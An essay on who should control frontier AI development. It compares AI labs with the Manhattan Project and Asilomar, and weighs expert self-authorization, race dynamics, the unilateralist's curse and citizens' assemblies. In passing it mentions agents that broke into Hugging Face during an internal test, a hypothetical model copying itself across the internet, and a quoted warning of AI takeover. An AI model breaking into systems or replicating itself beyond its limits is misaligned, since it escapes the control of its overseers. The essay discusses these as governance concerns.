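People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually mean that a government should spend heavily to win a race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites a congressional advisory commission that recommended such a program in 2024, and the US energy secretary, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Others compare AI with the bomb to make a point about responsibility. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the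 Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson that scientists' considerable influence gives them a profound moral and political responsibility.

One can reject the first comparison and accept the second. The claim about influence fits AI researchers better than the Chicago physicists, who could not have stopped the bombing. But the settings differ in at least five ways that affect how strong the case is for outside control of AI.

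| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1945 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the work | The Army | Universities and institutes, mostly with public money | Private companies |
| What the experts could gain | Salaries and reputation | Salaries and reputation, with patents just beginning | Salaries and often company shares |
| What the public could see | Nothing before Hiroshima | Published results | Released models, but little of the work inside the labs |
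| Developers | One American project | Many laboratories | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Main decision | Whether and how to use a finished weapon | Which experiments to do, and how | What to train, use and release, over and over again |

Private ownership strengthens the case for independent control. However badly officials handled Szilard's petition, the bomb belonged to a government led by an elected president, whereas nobody elected the directors of a frontier lab. In 2008, Paul Berg advised scientists to work out regulation with the public early, warning that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late". He was probably too gloomy, since governments regulate drug companies and airlines long after business has taken over. But he was right that such rules have to come from outside, because a company's scientists answer to its owners. Private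 ownership also makes independent control easier in one way. The Army could hardly check itself in 1945, but a public agency has no stake in a private lab unless the government invests in it or depends on its models.

**Company shares** also strengthen the case, though they make some warnings more believable. The Chicago physicists did not stand to get richer if Truman used the bomb. AI researchers with shares may lose a great deal if development slows, so signing "Pacing the Frontier" can go against their own interest. The same shares make them poor judges of when it is safe to speed up again. Berg's colleagues had trouble seeing the risks in their own experiments even though they had little more than discoveries at stake.

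The effect of **openness** is harder to judge. The Franck Report could claim to speak for a public that did not know about the danger. Anyone can now try a released AI model and form an opinion, which weakens the experts' claim to decide on the public's behalf and makes informed public control more practical. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. To control the risks of work inside the labs, outsiders need access to that work, which a released product does not give them.

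Gibbons notes that a president who orders a nuclear attack causes the deaths directly, whereas the harm from releasing an AI model may come later, through users who misuse it deliberately. She quotes two experts who find nothing comparable with nuclear weapons. This difference limits the analogy but strengthens the case for outside review before release, because it is hard to take back a capability that millions of people already have. Gibbons does find the comparison useful on sole authority. An American president can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, and the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and it would be strange to have that concern about presidents but not about the heads of AI companies.

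**Competition between developers** strengthens the case for common rules but weakens the case for relying on one government. By July 1945 Szilard could argue that Germany's defeat had ended the race. AI companies still have rivals, so they might build something they expect to regret. Suppose a powerful model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its maker gains 10 if all goes well, but every company loses 20 in a catastrophe. Building it is worth 5 minus 10, or −5, so a company with no rivals would not build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, holding back is worth −10, because the company bears the same risk and gains nothing, so it would rather build the model first.

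These numbers are invented, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result with a full economic model. In the model, companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging companies, regulating their resources or having a cautious public developer enter the race can help, but only in some circumstances. The result supports the employees' view that competitors may be unable to stop by themselves. It also shows why badly chosen rules might not help. If the rival is abroad, an American law may only change who wins.

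The main difference between AI and the bomb is that AI involves **repeated decisions**. The scientists of 1945 knew roughly which decision they wanted to influence and how little time was left, and nobody could reverse it once the bombs had fallen. A frontier lab decides every few months what to train next, how much to let the current model do, and whether to release it. No single petition can cover all of that, and there may never be an obvious moment for the public to refuse. The case for a permanent outside body is therefore stronger than it was in 1945, and such a body could learn from one model to the next, much as the NIH revised its rules while experiments continued. But an agency that has to approve every step may be judging outdated models, which is an argument against outside control. It would need inspectors who already know the work when a decision arrives, which is one reason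 the labs' treatment of employees who talk to evaluators matters so much.

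## Arguments for and against experts authorizing themselves

Anyone who wants an outside body to control frontier AI has to explain why the developers should not decide for themselves. Since 1939, scientists, officials and executives have made four arguments for authorizing themselves: they know best, the matter is too urgent or too secret to consult anyone, someone worse will do the work if they don't, and nobody needs permission to hold back.

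### Those who know best should decide

The idea that the wise should rule is at least as old as Plato. Applied to a dangerous technology, it goes like this:

1. Some decisions about the technology are better than others.
2. The people who work on it know best which decisions are better.
3. Whoever knows best should decide.
4. So the people who work on the technology should decide.

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

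Estlund accepts that authority does not always require consent, since most people never consented to their government, but he objects that reasonable people can doubt who the experts are. He argues that even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle a state to force Catholic doctrine on atheists, who have no way to see that the pope is right. AI experts disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe that a citizen can reasonably doubt any of them.

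The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He argued that a majority can push people around as much as a panel of experts can. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities and experts both boss people, but replied that some bosses are legitimate.

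Estlund compares democratic authority to that of a jury. A jailer who is sure that the jury made a mistake still may not free the prisoner, because trials tend to reach the right answer and because people who disagree about much else can accept the procedure. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would feel bound by it. Estlund therefore expects democracy to do more than count votes. By his standard, a legislature that voted on AI without listening to anyone who understood it would have a weak claim to obedience.

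*Authority and Expertise*, a philosophical article, makes a narrower case for experts' authority. It argues that an expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliability, but only if they don't have much the same problem when they try to obey the expert. A patient who knows no medicine can still check a surgeon's license and record, but a voter who cannot tell whether an AI model is safe will find it almost as hard to tell which chief executive to believe.

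The political scientist Robert Dahl questioned whether experts know best. In *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a Spanish extract from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he calls rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". Guardians need knowledge, including moral knowledge, and the will to pursue the public good. Dahl chose nuclear weapons because their extraordinary complexity and the danger they pose to so many people make them the best case for guardianship.

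Dahl then lists moral questions that nuclear planners must answer: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether they may threaten one to prevent it, when to use the weapons, what to aim at, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Technical training doesn't answer any of these. Dahl sees no reason to think the small circle of planners has unusual moral ability, and suspects that their specialization might even weaken it. In 1945 James Conant proposed aiming at a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, which fits that suspicion.

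A defender of guardianship could reply that ordinary citizens are not moral experts either. If physicists are as good at ethics as other citizens and better at physics, they should still make better decisions overall. This reply works when the facts settle most of the question, such as how thick a reactor's shielding should be. But the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. And where experts are reliable, a government can delegate the decision to them, which gives them a mandate.

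### No time to ask, or too secret to ask

The argument from urgency or secrecy doesn't require experts to be wiser than everyone else:

1. The decision cannot wait, or it depends on facts that would be dangerous to publish.
2. Consulting the public would take too long or give the facts away.
3. The experts are the only people in a position to decide without consulting it.
4. So the experts may decide.

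Firefighters break down doors without waiting for the owner's permission, but the town gave them that power beforehand, they did not start the fire, and someone else can ask afterward whether they had to break the door.

Self-authorized experts have often helped to create the urgency they cite. At Asilomar the biologists hurried to vote before their meeting ended, although the moratorium could have held a little longer. On AI, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over in the next six to 12 months. If he is right, legislators have very little time, but largely because the AI companies are moving so fast. The companies can't fairly use their own speed as a reason to leave the public out of the decision.

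Experts may need to act alone in an emergency even if they caused it. If a model started copying itself across the internet tonight, its developer should shut it down without consulting anyone. But urgency gives much less support to pressing ahead with something than to stopping it. In most emergencies, the experts can take a small step that prevents the immediate harm and leaves the larger choice to others.

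It also matters who declares the emergency, because people who would gain power from an emergency have a reason to believe there is one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an online essay, suggests that a group of citizens could set the limits of emergency action in advance. Officials could then respond quickly within those limits, and citizens could review afterward whether the officials had kept to them.

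Secrecy is a harder problem, because the US government could not have held a public debate about bombing Hiroshima without telling Japan about the bomb. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", and called this a plain statement of fact (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

Still, governments usually hide more than the danger requires. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* distinguishes the obstacles to democracy that nuclear weapons themselves create from those created by assumptions about strategy. People can debate whether to bomb cities without knowing how a bomb works or which city is the next target. Secrecy can also protect officials from the people they harm. According to *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, published by The Loop, secrecy made it easier for French nuclear tests in Polynesia to poison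 thousands of civilians with radiation. An AI company can have good reason to hide the files that would let a thief run its model, but this does not justify hiding what the model did in a safety test.

### If we do not, someone worse will

AI executives often argue that someone will build the technology anyway, so a careful developer should do it first. In 1939 physicists who feared a German bomb had a strong version of the same argument:

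1. Someone else may well build the technology, whatever we do.
2. If they have it and we don't, the result will be terrible.
3. If we have it too, we can prevent the worst.
4. So we should build it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began experiments toward a bomb late that year. He thought that if the Allies had one, they could deter Hitler by threatening to retaliate. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said he used this argument to "still my conscience".

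The argument depends on what the rival is doing, so it can stop being true. When Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he saw how enormous the American effort was and realized that Germany was unlikely to match it. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that intelligence showed no German work on a bomb, and a few days later Rotblat asked to leave.

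Very few other scientists left the project. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published about forty years later, Rotblat recalls why scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives, and others feared for their careers. Japan could not have replaced Germany as the feared rival because, according to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

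Rotblat also remembered General Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered correctly, the head of the Manhattan Project already saw the Soviet Union as the next rival before Germany was defeated. People who argue that they must build a technology before a rival does can nearly always find another rival.

The story of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's view that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarreling with them over French scientists, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing non-British members from his team. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and his wife was trapped in Poland. After the war he went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb.

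Brown's account makes Rotblat less of a lone hero, but it does not explain why his colleagues stayed. They may have stayed partly because they knew less than Groves did. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, says that by about the start of December 1944 Groves was convinced that Germany had no bomb, and that he tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. The scientists had to rely on Groves, who wanted the bomb finished, to tell them whether their reason for building it still held.

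Defenders of staying can point out that Rotblat's departure did nothing to stop the bomb, and that people who remain inside a project may influence it. Szilard remained, but the Army filed his petition away, so staying gave him little influence. Researchers may have more influence at a company that can't easily replace them. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has asked workers at frontier labs to consider leaving.

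AI workers who stay at a lab because they think it is the safest face rivals that certainly exist, unlike the German bomb that Manhattan Project scientists still feared in 1944. But if staff at five labs each believe theirs is the safest, at least four groups are wrong. Anyone who stays for this reason should decide in advance what evidence would make them leave, and should get it from someone other than their employer.

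The argument that a rival might build a technology first justifies at most building it, not every later use of it. Fear of a German bomb gave the Allies a reason to build their own, but not to drop it on Japan or to let the people who built it make that decision.

### Holding back needs no permission

Restraint looks like the one thing experts can always do on their own authority:

1. People may refrain from work that they have no duty to do.
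2. A moratorium is only an agreement to refrain.
3. So scientists need no mandate for a moratorium.

This argument is convincing for one person but less so for a whole field. Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of physics, and nobody else had a right to a say in that. If one pharmacist closes on Sundays, her customers can go to another, but if every pharmacist in town agrees to close, a sick person has some reason to complain. A moratorium works by leaving nobody else to do the research, so patients who would have benefited from it can't turn to other researchers.

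Sam Altman gave more weight to lost benefits when he explained how OpenAI's view of strict safeguards differs from Anthropic's. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes him saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, an objection that would apply equally to a more cautious choice by Amodei.

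Suppose that an AI model would lead to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year. If its developers paused for six months, 500 more patients would die. If the pause also removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, it would save 1,000 lives on average and be worth it. If the chance of the accident was 1 in 10,000, the pause would save only 100 lives on average and do more harm than good. Experts might estimate those chances better than anyone, though probably not well, but they have no special right to choose between the patients and the people whom an accident would kill.

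The best argument for letting experts pause work on their own authority is that a pause usually leaves the choice open, while a dangerous release may not. This justifies giving them considerable freedom to stop, at least for a while. The argument weakens as the pause goes on, because patients who die while a drug is delayed can't get it later.

Nor does the freedom to refrain cover starting again, which needs a different justification, as it did at Asilomar.

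### Five careful developers

Even well-meaning experts can do harm if several of them are able to act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want only the common good and can each take a step that would affect everyone. They show that if each person acts on their own judgment of whether the step is wise, somebody will take it more often than is best.

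*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, the developer who goes ahead with a dangerous AI model is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger.

Suppose a step in AI development is unsafe, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

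Developers probably don't make independent errors, because they hire one another's staff and use similar safety tests. The middle row of the table below shows a hypothetical case in which a shared test has a 5% chance of misleading all five developers, and separate mistakes raise each developer's total chance of error to 10%.

| Source of the errors | Chance that at least one developer wrongly judges the step safe | Chance that all five do |
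|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes only | 41% | 0.001% |
| A shared test and separate mistakes | 28% | 5% |
| The same mistake every time | 10% | 10% |

When developers' errors are correlated, it is less likely that any of them makes one, but more likely that they all do, leaving nobody to object. Correlation therefore weakens the remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose, a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. In its strictest form, no developer could go ahead until all five agreed. That would make disaster very unlikely if their errors were independent, but would not help if they always made the same mistake.

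Adding another developer who thinks like the others therefore helps little, just as five more plasmid experts at Asilomar would probably have missed the gap that Ephraim Anderson exposed.

A rule of unanimity would also block good ideas. If a step is safe and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 41%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. The principle would also have been a reason against any scientist breaking the secrecy rules in 1945 to warn the public. It is most useful for irreversible steps that a single developer can take.

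### What a vote in 1945 might have decided

Most of these objections to self-authorization are arguments for asking the public, but the public does not always choose restraint. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of using the new bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved (Gallup, 2005). A *Fortune* survey published that November, which appears in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946), offered more choices.

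| View of the atomic bombings | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| The United States should not have used any atomic bombs. | 4.5% |
| It should first have dropped one on an unpopulated region, and bombed a city only if Japan did not surrender. | 13.8% |
| It should have used the two bombs on cities, as it did. | 53.5% |
| It should quickly have used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. | 22.7% |
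| Don't know | 5.5% |

More Americans wanted more atomic bombs dropped than wanted a demonstration or no bombing at all. In the Chicago laboratory's July poll, only 15% of respondents had chosen to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The questions differed, but Szilard's petition would probably have lost a national vote by a wide margin.

The people in these surveys were judging the bombings after they had succeeded. Most respondents to the *Fortune* survey thought that Japan would otherwise have fought on for at least six months, and few could have known much about radiation sickness. Approval had fallen to 57% by 2005. In a later Pew survey, reported by Mahoning Matters, 35% said the bombings were justified, 31% said they were not and 33% were unsure.

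Even in October 1945, nearly 70% of Americans thought that nobody should ever use atomic weapons again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*. That is closer to what the Franck committee had predicted. Informed voters might have chosen differently before the attack, but nobody can be sure.

The more serious difficulty is that the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had no vote. A majority can accept a risk for itself, but it is hard to see how Americans could have accepted one for Japanese civilians. Yet few people think a country at war must ask its enemy's citizens for permission to fight, so consent can't be the only test of legitimacy in war. Some protections, such as the rule against deliberately killing civilians, have to hold whatever the voters want. Dahl finds the basis for that rule in every religion and moral system.

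### Who counts as the public

Workers and neighbors had a fairly clear claim to a voice on Harvard's laboratory, but AI might harm almost anyone. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, but the majorities are clear, and the Trump administration has still rejected a slowdown. The polls are good evidence of what Americans want, but they don't show what would be acceptable to people in Kenya or Indonesia, who may face the same risks and hope for different benefits.

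In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a similar complaint about "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. She asks who the "we" in the title is. The statement called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society, but it gave society no part in the decision.

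One answer is to give everyone affected by a decision a say in it, but who is affected depends on what is decided. If a lab never trains a model, nobody bears its risks, but patients may miss out on a treatment it could have helped develop. If the lab releases the model, everyone may bear the risks. Giving a say to people who could suffer serious harm from at least one of the options, and who cannot easily avoid that harm, would be more practical. For the strongest AI models, this group still includes most of the world, as well as those patients.

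### Legislatures, international bodies and a citizens' assembly

Legislatures have a mandate from voters and can enforce what they decide. Their main weakness is that they act slowly. Congress took ten months to settle who would control atomic energy. If the worst dangers of AI are six to twelve months away, new legislation for each model would come too late.

But a legislature can set limits once and let an agency with its own experts apply them to each AI model. Even so, a country can enforce its law only as far as its power extends, and foreigners have no vote on it.

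**International bodies** can represent more of the people at risk, though normally through their governments. They can enforce little that the strongest countries oppose, and voters may not want to give them more power. In Jackson's collection of polls, 71% of Americans in October 1945 wanted their country to keep the secret of the bomb, and only 17% wanted to put it under the United Nations Security Council. Yet 65% expected other countries to develop their own bombs.

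**A citizens' assembly** is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes one on the speed of AI development. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of AI labs and national governments.

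Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their positions. Each would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if he fears that someone else is about to. American labs and officials say that if they slow down, China will win. Landemore and Tang argue that competitors need assurance that the others are slowing down too, which requires inspection and a witness everyone trusts. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply limits the labs wrote can't reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government.

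This is hopeful, but it works only if the competitors agree that the danger is high. In the invented example from the previous section, a company gained 10 from building a powerful model safely, and every company lost 20 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, compared with zero if everybody holds back. When *p* is above one third, a company would rather hold back as long as its rivals do, so a trusted witness might be enough. But if a company puts the chance at 20%, building is worth 4, and it would take a law to stop the company even if it trusted its rivals completely.

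Speed is an obvious problem for an assembly meant to represent the world. In her August essay, Landemore suggests starting with a consultation through the chatbots people already use, which could produce draft principles within months. Live online discussions would then improve the draft, and national assemblies would follow, then a global one, which the United Nations could convene. The first stage is technically realistic, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

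Such a consultation would also depend on the companies whose power it is supposed to limit, because their models would summarize the answers. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* that found AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. The analogy is fair for principles that people can revise, but less reassuring if the draft governs an irreversible decision.

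The objection about competence is weaker if the assembly gets the right task. The online essay on AI assemblies argues that citizens are well suited to judging how much risk to accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure quickly. The example of the Cambridge review board supports the claim about risk. However, the assembly's organizers would still choose its questions and witnesses, so they could steer it much as the organizers of Asilomar steered the biologists.

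Enforcement is the biggest difficulty. Landemore compares the principles she wants to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. Countries and companies that refused to take part might lose their reputations and their access to shared safety research or computer chips. She admits that many of the Declaration's signatories violate it every day. A company that expected a decisive lead over its rivals might well put up with the criticism.

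A legislature could give a citizens' assembly some force by passing a law, before the assembly decides, that forbids training any model whose estimated risk exceeds the level the assembly chooses. Citizens would decide how much risk is acceptable, independent evaluators would estimate each model's risk, and the companies would do neither. The law would still bind only the labs within that legislature's jurisdiction.
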